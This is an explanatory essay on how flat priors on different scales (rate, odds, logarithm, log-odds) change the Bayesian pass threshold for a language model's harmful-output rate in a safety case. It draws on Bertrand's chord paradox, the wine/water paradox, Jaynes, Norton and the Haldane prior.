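# Flat priors on a language model's harmful-output rate: how the choice of scale changes a Bayesian safety case

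## Priors, pass thresholds and safety cases

Before releasing a language model, developers commonly send it a set of test prompts and count the harmful answers. They want to know the *harmful-output rate*, p, which is the probability that the model's answer to a prompt is harmful. A finite test cannot determine p exactly. Even if no answer is harmful, p could be zero or merely small. Bayesian statistics can turn the result into a probability distribution over the possible values of p, but the calculation needs a starting distribution, the *prior*. An evaluator who knows nothing about the rate may choose a *flat prior*, which gives equal intervals equal probability. But a rate can be expressed as p itself, as odds or as a logarithm, and a prior that is flat on one of these *scales* is not flat on the others. Two evaluators who both claim to know nothing about the rate can therefore reach different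 conclusions from the same test results about whether the model passes.

### Where the claim sits in a safety case

Disagreement between priors matters most when a release decision depends on the resulting estimate. A *safety case* can support such a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes full safety cases as an aspiration the company is building towards.

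Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their sample objective is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The running example here is the more modest claim that, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of answers are harmful. The 1% is the *tolerable rate*, p0, and belongs to the objectives, or to a sub-claim beneath them. The scope states which prompts, users and settings the claim covers. The test record is the evidence. The prior is part of the argument, in the step from the test record to a conclusion about p.

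The two percentages are easy to confuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun, and such predictions have come true 19 times in 20, so the 95% measures how far to trust the prediction. In the running example, the 1% describes the model and the 95% is the *required confidence*, the probability that p is at most 1%.

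Nothing requires the figure to be 95%. Standards for aircraft software and car electronics fix how much assurance a given risk demands, but Barrett and colleagues found none for frontier AI. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a UK AI Security Institute post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists quantifying confidence among the open problems. Having 95% confidence in one claim also does not give 95% confidence in the whole case. In a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

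Some safety engineers would object to giving a test result so much weight. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because the test planes did not crash. On that view, a bound on the harmful-output rate can be part of a safety case, but a case that rests on it alone is weak.

### Trials and their likelihood

A *trial* is one counted unit of testing, here one prompt and its answer. Its outcome has a probability because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 answers for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Even at temperature zero, about 5.5% of answers were failures, which included non-refusals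 as well as explicitly harmful responses. Chance also enters when the evaluator draws prompts from a larger pool, and p covers both sources.

The usual mathematics rests on two assumptions. The first is that p stays constant from trial to trial, which requires the same model, settings, prompt pool and standard of harm throughout. If any of these changes, p may change too. Kaur (2026) stresses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone. A clean test on one pool of prompts therefore places no limit on the rate among real users unless the safety case also argues that the two populations are alike.

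The other assumption is that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probability of harm in the next. Test sets often violate this assumption because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates. Kaur roughly corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

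The unit of counting needs the same care. Anthropic's published record for its Claude 2 model, which Kaur examines, reports four flagged prompts out of 328, with five answers sampled for each prompt. This gives a rate per prompt, but not enough information to calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what a user experiences.

Where both assumptions hold, probabilities multiply. A *clean trial*, one without a harmful output, has probability 1 − p, so n clean trials in a row have probability

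(1 − p)^n.

This probability, treated as a function of p with the result held fixed, is the *likelihood*. For 100 clean trials, it is about 0.90 if p is 0.1%, 0.37 if p is 1%, and 0.006 if p is 5%. If k of the n trials produce harmful outputs, the likelihood is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n − k).

### The benchmark of 299 clean trials

Evaluators can set a standard without any prior. Suppose the true rate sits exactly at the tolerable 1%, and ask how many trials it takes before an entirely clean run has a probability of at most 5%. The condition is

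0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07,

which rounds up to 299. At 298 trials the probability is still 5.004%. Any rate above 1% makes a clean run of 299 rarer still. Kaur arrives at the same figure and notes that seven of eight widely used evaluation suites contain at least that many prompts.

Reversing the calculation gives an upper limit on p for any number n of clean trials. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, long familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use it when they read a report of no complications in more than 30 patients. For 520 clean trials, the rule gives a limit of 0.58%, compared with 0.57% from the exact formula.

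The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that also handles tests that find harmful outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to the probability that a language model produces harm, and points out that when harm is rare, getting a lower limit above zero takes an enormous number of samples.

All these limits describe how a testing procedure behaves in the long run. They do not give the probability that a particular model that passed is within the tolerable rate, which can be very different. For example, if 900 of 1,000 models have a rate of 1.1% and the other 100 have a rate of 0.1%, each of the 900 has less than a 4% chance of completing 299 trials without a harmful output, so about 33 of them pass. About 74 of the 100 better models also pass, so nearly a third of the models that pass exceed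 the tolerable rate.

### Bayes' rule and the beta distribution

The probability that a model which passed is within the limit depends on how common the different rates were before the test. These frequencies were given for the imaginary population, but for a single new model we have to use a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate rate. *Bayes' rule* combines the prior with the test result. We multiply the prior probability of each rate by the likelihood of the result at that rate, then divide by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to one. The resulting distribution is called the *posterior*.

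Take three candidate rates, equally probable at the start, and 100 clean trials:

| Candidate rate | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1/3 | 0.606 | 0.202 | 81.4% |
| 2% | 1/3 | 0.133 | 0.044 | 17.8% |
| 5% | 1/3 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.8% |

Only the lowest candidate rate is tolerable, so the posterior probability that p is at most 1% is 81%, short of the required 95%. The *pass threshold*, the smallest number of trials that reaches the required confidence, is 194 here if every trial is clean. A more suspicious evaluator might assign a prior probability of 10% to the lowest rate and 45% to each of the others. The same 100 clean trials then give the tolerable rate a posterior probability of 49%, and the pass threshold rises to 293.

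With only two candidate rates, Bayes' rule has a simpler form, in which the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. Kaur uses this form to measure how much a clean test shifts the odds. For example, 458 clean trials shift the odds tenfold in favour of a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%. The posterior odds still depend on the prior odds, so Kaur's template for reporting a clean test includes a place for them.

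In reality p can take any value between 0 and 1, and the prior becomes a curve, a *probability density*, in which the area above an interval is the probability of that interval. A convenient family of such curves is the *beta distribution*. Beta(a, b), with a and b both positive, has a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior on p. The convenience lies in the update. Multiplying this density by the likelihood p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) merely adds to the exponents, so that

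Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

Each harmful output adds one to the first parameter of the beta distribution, and each clean trial adds one to the second. After 100 clean trials, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(1, 101), which has a mean just under 1%. The evaluator then computes the posterior probability that the harmful-output rate is below p0 and compares it with 95% to decide whether the model passes.

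### Indifference and the choice of scale

That leaves the choice of a and b, or of some other starting curve. The traditional rule for someone without information is the *principle of indifference*, which John Maynard Keynes named in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Under this rule, alternatives have equal probability if there is no known reason to favour one over another. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, warns that the rule quickly leads to paradoxes. It causes little trouble for the faces of a die, but applying it to a continuous quantity requires deciding which intervals count as equal. Old puzzles about a random chord of a circle and a mixture of wine and water depend on this choice.

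The *change-of-variables formula* shows what happens to a rate. Let θ = g(p) be another scale for the same quantity, where g steadily rises or steadily falls. A small interval of p and the matching interval of θ describe the same state of affairs, so they must have the same probability. Since g stretches or squeezes the width of the interval, the density has to compensate:

density of θ = density of p ÷ |g′(p)|.

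If the density of p is flat, the density of θ = g(p) is flat only where the slope g′ is constant. The slope is constant when switching from fractions to percentages, but not for most other changes of scale. For the logarithm, g(p) = ln p and the slope is 1/p, so a flat prior on p becomes a density on the log scale that grows in proportion to p. For the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), a flat prior on p puts half of the probability on odds between 0 and 1 and half on odds above 1.

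A flat prior on ln p has a density proportional to 1/p on the ordinary scale. Its total is infinite unless the evaluator sets a *floor*, ε, the smallest rate that the prior allows. With a floor of one in a million, the range up to 1 contains six factors of ten, each with probability one sixth, and four of them lie below 1%. Before any testing, this evaluator therefore assigns a 67% probability to the model being tolerable. An evaluator with a flat prior on p assigns 1%, although neither evaluator claims to know anything about the model.

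Testing reduces the difference between the results of flat priors on different scales, but doesn't eliminate it. In *Statistical Inference*, Wolpert compares the posteriors from a flat prior on p and a flat prior on the logarithm of the odds. After k events in n trials, these are Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) and Beta(k, n − k). With one harmful output in 300 trials, the first has a mean of 0.66% and the second 0.33%. With no harmful outputs, the second is not a probability distribution, because its total is infinite. The flat prior on the log-odds also has an infinite total, which makes it *improper*, and whether an improper prior gives a usable posterior depends on the data. Wolpert finds it disappointing that an apparently arbitrary choice of scale should affect the inference, and turns to a rule of Harold Jeffreys that gives the same prior on any scale.

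How far can the choice of scale move the pass threshold? In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found that only two of the common priors meant to express ignorance agree with the classical benchmark, the rule of three. These are the flat prior on p and a prior due to Arnold Zellner. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when the event has not occurred. If the conflict is wide enough to turn a fail into a pass, must a safety case fix its scale before testing starts, so that nobody can choose one after seeing the results?

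## Bertrand's chord and the mixture of wine and water

Mathematicians have argued about flat priors on different scales since at least 1889, when Joseph Bertrand published a problem about a circle. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle, then pick a random chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle. How probable is it that this chord is longer than the triangle's sides? Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, sets out Bertrand's three ways of applying the principle of indifference:

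- Equal directions: fix one end of the chord and give every direction from that point the same probability. The possible directions span 180 degrees, and the chord is long enough only in the middle 60, so the answer is 1/3.
- Equal lengths: fix a radius and choose the point where the chord crosses it at a right angle, with equal probability for equal lengths of the radius. The chord is long enough if the point lies in the inner half, so the answer is 1/2.
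- Equal areas: choose the chord's midpoint, with equal probability for equal areas inside the circle. The midpoints of the longer chords fill a circle of half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each of the three methods puts a flat prior on a different function of r, the distance from the chord's midpoint to the centre of the circle. The chord is longer than the side of the triangle whenever r is less than half the radius. The prior is flat on r if equal lengths get equal probability, on r² if equal areas do, and on the angle whose sine is r divided by the radius if equal directions do.

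Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed, and most later writers agreed. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) quotes ten authors on the problem. Only Émile Borel committed to an answer, and he did not prove it. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference, and distributions that meet this condition can give any answer from 0 to 1.

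The difficulty remains even if we restrict the principle to a finite list of possibilities. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, recalls an example from Keynes. If we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, the principle gives France a probability of 1/3, but this rises to 1/2 if we merge the other two into the British Isles. *Against Self-Location* (2024) likewise warns that the outcomes listed in a problem's description may not be the right ones to treat as equally likely.

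### Wine, water and the odds of harm

The mixture of wine and water, which Richard von Mises introduced in 1928, is closer to the evaluator's problem. *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox* (Parker and Jeynes, 2023) quotes a version by Jeffrey Mikkelson. A liquid contains only wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. The problem is to find the probability that the ratio is at most 2.

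With a flat prior on wine/water, the answer is the share of the range that lies below 2:

(2 − 1/3) / (3 − 1/3) = 0.625.

But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3. Wine/water is at most 2 exactly when water/wine is at least 1/2, so a flat prior on water/wine gives

(3 − 1/2) / (3 − 1/3) = 0.9375.

The odds of harm and the odds against harm have the same relationship. If wine stands for harmful answers and water for harmless ones, wine/water is p/(1 − p) and water/wine is (1 − p)/p. Suppose an evaluator knows only that the odds against harm lie between 10 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, so that p is between about 0.1% and 9.1%. The tolerable rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 against. Before a single trial, the choice of scale gives these probabilities:

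| Flat prior on | Wine at most twice the water | Flat prior on | p at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine/water | 62.5% | Odds of harm | 9.2% |
| Share of wine | 83.3% | p | 10.0% |
| Logarithm of wine/water | 81.5% | Log-odds of harm | 50.2% |
| Water/wine | 93.75% | Odds against harm | 91.0% |

The disagreement is larger for the language model because the range is wider. The highest odds are 100 times the lowest, while the highest ratio of wine to water is only nine times the lowest.

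Norton argues that nothing could justify preferring one of the two ratios when both have the same range. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other, so any reason for favouring wine/water is equally a reason for favouring water/wine. We should therefore treat the two ratios alike, which requires a probability of 50% that there is more wine than water. This rules out a flat prior on either ratio, since a flat prior on wine/water gives 75% and one on water/wine gives 25%.

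A flat prior on the logarithm meets the requirement, because inverting a ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm. Norton points out that infinitely many other distributions also meet it, including a flat prior on the share of wine. Symmetry fixes the probability that wine/water is at most 1, but the probability that it is at most 2 can be anything from 50% to 100%. Parker and Jeynes report that Michael Deakin reached the same range.

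Other authors have defended single answers within this range. Mikkelson's *Dissolving the wine/water paradox* (2004), an attempt to rescue the principle of indifference, arrived at 5/6, the same answer that a flat prior on the share of wine gives. Marc Burock arrived at 0.764, and Gerville-Réache prefers 0.9375. Parker and Jeynes themselves get 0.816 by adding Benford's law, an observed pattern in the leading digits of many real data sets, so their answer depends on a fact about the world that isn't part of the puzzle.

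### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought people had been wrong to apply the principle of indifference to events rather than to problems. In his view, intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally probable, but we can often tell when two problems are equivalent. If our knowledge is the same in both, we must assign the same probabilities. The answer therefore cannot depend on anything the problem leaves unspecified, such as the size of Bertrand's circle.

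To apply this to the chord, Jaynes imagined tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. The direction in which an observer faces is irrelevant, so the probability density of the chord's midpoint can depend only on its distance from the centre. Next, Jaynes considered a smaller circle with the same centre. A straw that crosses the smaller circle also crosses the larger one, and the midpoints should follow the same pattern in both, apart from the change of size. This condition leaves a family of distributions in which the midpoint lies within a fraction t of the radius with probability

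t^q,

where q is a positive number still to be found. The chord is longer than the side of the triangle when t is below 1/2. Equal lengths corresponds to q = 1 and equal areas to q = 2, while equal directions is not in the family at all.

The last step is to move the circle slightly to one side. The same straw now forms a different chord with a different midpoint, but the problem is the same for both circles. Their probabilities match only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

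Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position at a circle five inches across. The chords from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted lengths. Jaynes had expected this because someone without the skill to be sure of hitting the circle could not produce different patterns on neighbouring circles. He also warned against abandoning the principle of indifference altogether. The odds of poker hands depend on it, and James Clerk Maxwell used it to predict the viscosity of gases before experiments confirmed his result.

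Drory objects that the answer of 1/2 depends on choosing chords by tossing straws. Suppose we throw darts instead, and each dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle moves, the midpoint stays where it is and the chord changes. The same three symmetries, of rotation, size and position, now require equal probability for equal areas, and the answer is 1/4. The answer is 1/3 if the experimenter spins a needle at the centre to choose a point on the circle, walks there, and spins again to choose the chord's direction. On this account, the straw-tossing experiment doesn't confirm Jaynes's answer to Bertrand's question, because Jaynes's equations described straw-tossing from the start. As Drory notes, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel had already objected that choosing a physical procedure changes the problem.

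The objection seems right, but it leaves some room for indifference. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle, provided the question is unambiguous and we apply the principle at the point where the randomness enters. For chords, we can meet these conditions by saying whether we are throwing straws or darts. It is much less clear how to meet them for a harmful-output rate. An evaluator has one model with one unknown rate, and nobody drew that rate from a range by a known procedure. We could treat training as the random process, but knowing how rates vary between training runs would already be substantial information.

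Jaynes admitted that he did not see how to apply the method to wine and water. He suggested that the puzzle leaves so much open that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting symmetries. Norton observes that Jaynes's later textbook omits this admission, although the difficulty remained. But the summary of one of its chapters, *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), describes the step from prior information to a unique prior as the unfinished half of probability theory.

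### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton takes these failures to show that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. He finds nothing wrong with the principles of indifference and symmetry, which both rest on the idea that a difference in belief needs a reason. They lead to contradictions only when we also require beliefs to obey the rules of probability.

Norton's example applies directly to the evaluator. Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. We could just as well describe it by

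1 − x or 1 − √(2x − x²).

Each new quantity also lies between 0 and 1, and applying either formula twice brings back x. Each change therefore gives a problem symmetric with the original, so the probabilities should be the same before and after it. This requires half of the probability to lie below 0.5 for 1 − x, and half to lie below 0.293 for the other formula. Both requirements can hold only if there is no probability between 0.293 and 0.5. Norton extends the comparison to the rest of the range and finds that the probability must be zero everywhere, even though it has to add up to one.

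Norton instead proposes a single degree of belief, "ignorance", which applies equally to every claim that could be true or false. An evaluator in this state would believe equally that p is at most 1%, that it is at most 10%, and that it is above 10%. Probabilities can't generally behave like this, because the probability that p is at most 10% equals the probability that it is at most 1% plus the probability that it is above 1% but no more than 10%.

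Norton accepts that such a state resists Bayesian updating, so an evaluator who starts from it could not reach the required 95% confidence after any number of clean trials. A safety case with a Bayesian pass threshold therefore has to start from a probability distribution. If Norton is right, the evaluator can't defend that distribution by saying it represents knowing nothing, and a flat prior expresses partial ignorance at best.

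### Knowledge that selects the scale

According to Norton, equal probabilities are legitimate if we know enough to say which possibilities should be equal. For the wine, we might know that a waiter pours a fixed measure of water, then adds wine and stops at a random point within the allowed range. A flat prior on wine/water is then reasonable, and the answer is 0.625. If the waiter pours a fixed measure of wine and a random amount of water, the answer is 0.9375. If the waiter fills a straight-sided glass with wine to a random height and tops it up with water, the share of wine has a flat distribution and the answer is 0.833.

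Norton reports that the statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman suggest using scientific judgement to decide how finely to divide up the possibilities. He replies that a reason for preferring one division doesn't help someone who doesn't know it. This is a good objection to calling the resulting prior ignorant, but not to using it. An evaluator who has measured the harmful-output rates of similar models could see whether those rates are spread more evenly in p or in its logarithm, and choose the scale accordingly. Others could then check the reason for the choice, which they can't do with a bare claim of ignorance.

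### Jaynes's argument for the log-odds prior

Jaynes also applied the symmetry method to an unknown probability of success, which has the same mathematical form as a harmful-output rate. Jaynes imagined a large population of people who hold different beliefs about the probability of a success because they have read different newspapers. Everyone then receives the same new piece of evidence, which is a times as probable if there will be a success as if there won't. By Bayes' rule, someone whose probability was p moves to

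p′ = ap / (1 − p + ap).

So everyone multiplies their odds by a. If a is 2, a person at 1% moves to 1.98%, and a person at 50% moves to 66.7%. On the log-odds scale, both move the same distance, ln a.

Jaynes defined complete ignorance as a state of total confusion in the population. Each person's belief changes, but the number of people with beliefs in any given range stays the same. For this to hold whatever the value of a, the distribution of beliefs must look the same after a shift of any size along the log-odds scale, so it must be flat on that scale. The slope of ln(p/(1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the change-of-variables formula gives a density on the ordinary scale proportional to

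1 / (p(1 − p)).

This density is about 25 times as high at p = 1% as at p = 50%, and it rises without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

The argument depends on treating p as a belief about whether something will happen. New evidence changes such a belief, but it doesn't change how often a language model gives harmful answers, only the evaluator's opinion of that rate. An evaluator could therefore be ignorant of the rate without being in the position of Jaynes's confused population. The prior also treats harmful and harmless answers symmetrically, so a model that is harmful 99.9% of the time is as plausible at the outset as one harmful 0.1% of the time. Few evaluators would believe that about a model they were considering releasing.

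Norton criticises a related argument by Jaynes about two experimenters who measure an unknown time in different units. Jaynes held that they had the same knowledge and so should use the same prior, which leads to a flat prior on the logarithm of the time. Norton replies that they know how their units are related. If one uses minutes and the other seconds, both know that the first will get a number 60 times smaller. A sceptic could make much the same objection about the population, whose members know which way the new evidence pointed.

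Jaynes recommended the log-odds prior only for some unknown probabilities, such as the probability that a sample of an unidentified chemical dissolves in water. If one sample from a jar dissolves, a chemist expects all the others to dissolve too, but a flat prior on p gives the next one a probability of only 2/3. Updating the log-odds prior on one success and one failure produces the flat prior on p, so Jaynes thought the flat prior appropriate for someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible.

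On that reading, an evaluator who knows that a model can produce both harmful and harmless answers should start with a flat prior on p. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the model can produce harmful answers should start with the log-odds prior. But if the test then finds no harmful answers, that prior gives no usable posterior, however many trials the test contains.

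## A language-model evaluation with no harmful outputs

Suppose a language model gives n answers in a test and none is harmful. The model passes if the posterior probability that its harmful-output rate p is at most 1% reaches 95%. The likelihood of a clean test is (1 − p)^n whichever scale the evaluator uses. So if two evaluators with flat priors need different numbers of clean answers to pass the model, the difference comes entirely from the scales on which their priors are flat.

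### Flat priors on the rate and on the odds

With a flat prior on p, n clean trials give the posterior Beta(1, n + 1), whose density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) works through this case and finds that the probability of a rate between 0 and b is

1 − (1 − b)^(n + 1).

For b = 1%, the posterior probability that the harmful-output rate is below b reaches 95% when 0.99^(n + 1) is at most 0.05. This requires n + 1 to be at least 299, so the pass threshold is 298 clean trials. After 100 clean trials, the probability is only 64%.

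An evaluator who reports a two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% of the probability in each tail, needs 367 clean trials to bring the upper end down to 1%. The safety case depends only on whether p is too high, so the relevant figure is the 298 clean trials needed for a one-sided 95% bound.

For the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), the slope is 1/(1 − p)². A flat prior on the odds therefore has a density on the ordinary scale proportional to

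1 / (1 − p)².

This prior has the form of Beta(1, −1), which is improper because its density rises too steeply near p = 1. Multiplying by the likelihood gives (1 − p)^(n − 2), so the posterior is Beta(1, n − 1), which is proper from the second clean trial onwards. The probability that p is at most 1% is 1 − 0.99^(n − 1), and the pass threshold is 300 clean trials.

Switching from a flat prior on the rate to a flat prior on the odds has the same effect as removing two clean trials from the evaluation. The effect is small even though the flat prior on the odds gives overwhelming weight to models that are almost always harmful, because clean trials rule out such models very quickly. Even a model that is harmful only half the time has less than one chance in 1,000 of giving ten harmless answers in a row. After a few hundred clean trials, only rates up to about 2% still matter, and in that range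 the rate and the odds are nearly equal. A rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 1.01%, and a rate of 2% to odds of 2.04%. The effect is exactly two trials because the flat prior on the odds, written in terms of the rate p, has two factors of 1/(1 − p), and each cancels the factor of 1 − p that one clean trial contributes to the likelihood.

Cutting high rates out of the prior makes little difference for the same reason. In *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, Tasche (2011) compares a flat prior over all default rates with one that stops at 10%, for banks that have seen few or no borrowers default, and gets almost identical estimates. If our evaluator also stops the prior at 10%, the prior probability that the model is tolerable rises from 1% to 10%, but the evaluator still needs 298 clean trials. If the prior stops at 2%, that probability rises to 50%,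 and the evaluator still needs 293.

### Flat priors on the logarithm

After n clean trials, the flat prior on ln p gives a posterior density that, between the floor ε and 1, is proportional to

(1 − p)^n / p.

The area under this curve has no formula as simple as the earlier ones, but a computer can easily calculate it. With a floor of one in 10,000, the range covers four factors of ten, two below 1% and two above, so each side starts with the same weight, ln 100 (about 4.61). After 105 clean trials, the weight has fallen to 0.198 above 1% but only to 3.786 below it. The share above 1% is then 4.98%, compared with 5.05% after 104 trials, so the pass threshold is 105 clean trials.

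This evaluator and the one whose flat prior on p stops at 2% both start with a 50% probability that the model is tolerable, but this evaluator needs 105 clean trials and the other needs 293. They spread that 50% differently over the tolerable rates. The evaluator who uses the logarithm gives a probability of 25% to rates below 0.1%, and the other gives them 5%. A model with a rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of completing 105 clean trials. At 0.9% the chance is 39%, close to the 35% at exactly 1%, so a clean test of this length does little to separate rates just below the limit from rates just above it. Far fewer clean trials are enough for someone who already thought that a tolerable model would probably be far below the limit.

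Astone and D'Agostini (1999), in *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, discuss the choice of scale for a prior on the rate of gravitational-wave bursts. They suggest that researchers who don't know a rate's order of magnitude may feel equally unsure about each factor of ten, which leads to a flat prior on the logarithm. They consider a flat prior on the rate itself hardly ever reasonable if taken literally. Suppose a month of observation detects nothing. A flat prior on the rate then gives a 95% upper limit of three bursts per month, which researchers would happily publish. But the same posterior gives a 99% probability that the rate is above 0.01 bursts per month, which few of them would want to assert after detecting nothing.

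Likewise, an evaluator with a flat prior on p must believe after 298 clean trials, with 97% probability, that the model gives harmful answers more often than once in 10,000, although the test was far too short to show this. The belief comes from the prior, which gave all rates below one in 10,000 a combined probability of 0.01%. At least this error makes the safety case more demanding.

Astone and D'Agostini nevertheless accept the flat prior on the rate as a convention. People who build a detector usually think it has a good chance of detecting something. The physicists tried three priors that express this expectation, and all gave nearly the same results as the flat one. An evaluator who chooses 300 prompts expecting to find some harmful answers could use the same defence, but it wouldn't suit an evaluator who expects to find none.

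### The role of the floor

The flat prior on the logarithm doesn't have a single pass threshold, because the answer depends on the floor:

| Floor | Prior probability that p is at most 1% | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 178 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 105 |
| 1 in a million | 67% | 59 |
| 1 in a billion | 78% | 33 |
| 1 in 10^40 | 95% | 0 |

Each time the evaluator lowers the floor tenfold, the tolerable rates gain another 2.3 units of weight, which a short test with no harmful outputs hardly reduces. If the range covers d factors of ten, the prior probability that p is at most 1% is 1 − 2/d. With d = 40 this is 95%, so the model passes before anyone has tested it. The floor is then a rate of one in 10^40, at which a model answering ten billion prompts a day would take more than 10^27 years, on average, to produce a harmful answer.

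Nobody would propose that floor, but choosing among more ordinary ones requires evidence other than the test result. A run of 59 clean trials has a probability of 99.4% if the rate is one in 10,000 and 99.99% if it is one in a million. Astone and D'Agostini show how little such data can distinguish low rates by dividing the likelihood at each rate by the likelihood at zero. Where the ratio is close to 1, the data barely change the researcher's beliefs. After n clean trials, the ratio is close to 1 at all rates far below 1/n.

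Much larger samples are one possibility. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five models. Olmo-3-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of the requests and none to the rest. A floor of one in 10,000 would therefore be hard to defend for a single request of that kind. But p is an average over the prompt pool, so a few prompts that often draw harmful answers can keep it well above the rate for a typical prompt.

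Another approach starts from how heavily people will use the model. Angell and colleagues point out that a rate of one in a million still means one harmful answer a day, on average, if the model handles a million queries daily. An evaluator might choose a floor below which differences in the rate have no practical importance. Such a floor justifies treating rates of one in a billion and one in a trillion alike, but not giving them a large share of the prior probability.

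The floor matters less on the scale 1/p, the average number of answers per harmful one, but only because a flat prior on 1/p already puts so much probability on low rates. With a floor of one in a million, 1/p runs from 1 to 1,000,000, and the model is tolerable if 1/p is at least 100. The flat prior therefore gives a 99.99% probability that the model is tolerable, so it passes without a test. It would still pass without one even if the floor were one in 2,000. A flat prior on the odds against harm, 1/p − 1, is the same prior, because subtracting 1 doesn't change the length of any interval.

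### The Haldane prior

If the evaluator removes the floor from the flat prior on ln p, the weight between 0 and 1% becomes infinite, while the weight above 1% stays finite. The same is true for any positive limit in place of 1%. As the floor approaches zero, the posterior concentrates at zero, and the evaluator becomes certain that the model is safe. This happens even with no trials, and running clean trials would not make the certainty more reasonable.

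Jaynes's flat prior on the log-odds fails in a slightly different way. Its density, 1/(p(1 − p)), has infinite weight near both p = 0 and p = 1. A single trial with no harmful output cancels the factor 1/(1 − p) and makes the weight near p = 1 finite, but the weight near p = 0 remains infinite.

Statisticians call this the *Haldane prior*, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who proposed it in 1932 for estimating the rate of rare events. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, note that Harold Jeffreys had derived it in a book eight months earlier. The prior is an awkward choice for rare events because it fails whenever none appear in the sample. *Application of Bayesian probability theory to the measurement of binomial data* describes this problem for particle physicists who filter their data and find that no events survive.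 With this prior, they would have to conclude that no event will ever pass the filter. The paper recommends a flat prior on the rate for setting an upper limit in that situation.

In *The Counter-intuitive Non-informative Prior for the Bernoulli Family*, Zhu and Lu (2004) treat the Haldane prior as the limit of Beta(c, c) as c approaches zero. They measure a prior's influence by how far it moves the posterior mean from the observed frequency k/n. Beta(c, c) moves it as far as 2c extra observations would, half of them harmful and half harmless. The flat prior on p is Beta(1, 1), so it has the effect of two extra observations, while priors close to Haldane's have almost no effect and are the least informative by this measure.

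Yet those same priors put nearly all their probability close to 0 and 1, which strongly affects whether a model meets a pass threshold. Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives a 48% probability that p is at most 1%. One clean trial nearly rules out rates near 1 and raises that probability to 95.5%, so the model passes after a single harmless answer. Zhu and Lu caution that agreement with the observed frequency isn't necessarily the right test of whether a prior is uninformative, and it is clearly the wrong test for a safety case.

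A floor makes the log-odds prior usable again. If the odds of harm can range from 1:1,000,000 to 1,000,000:1, the prior probability that p is at most 1% is 33%, and the pass threshold is 60. This threshold is one higher than under a flat prior on the logarithm of p with the same floor, because the log-odds prior's density has an extra factor of 1/(1 − p).

Haldane's 1932 paper also contains a more transparent way to represent the belief that a rate might be zero. In an example from plant genetics, he gave one particular value a lump of probability and spread the rest over a range. Jeffreys later based his significance tests on the same idea, giving zero half of the prior probability. In an interview that Etz and Wagenmakers quote, he called these tests his main contribution to statistics.

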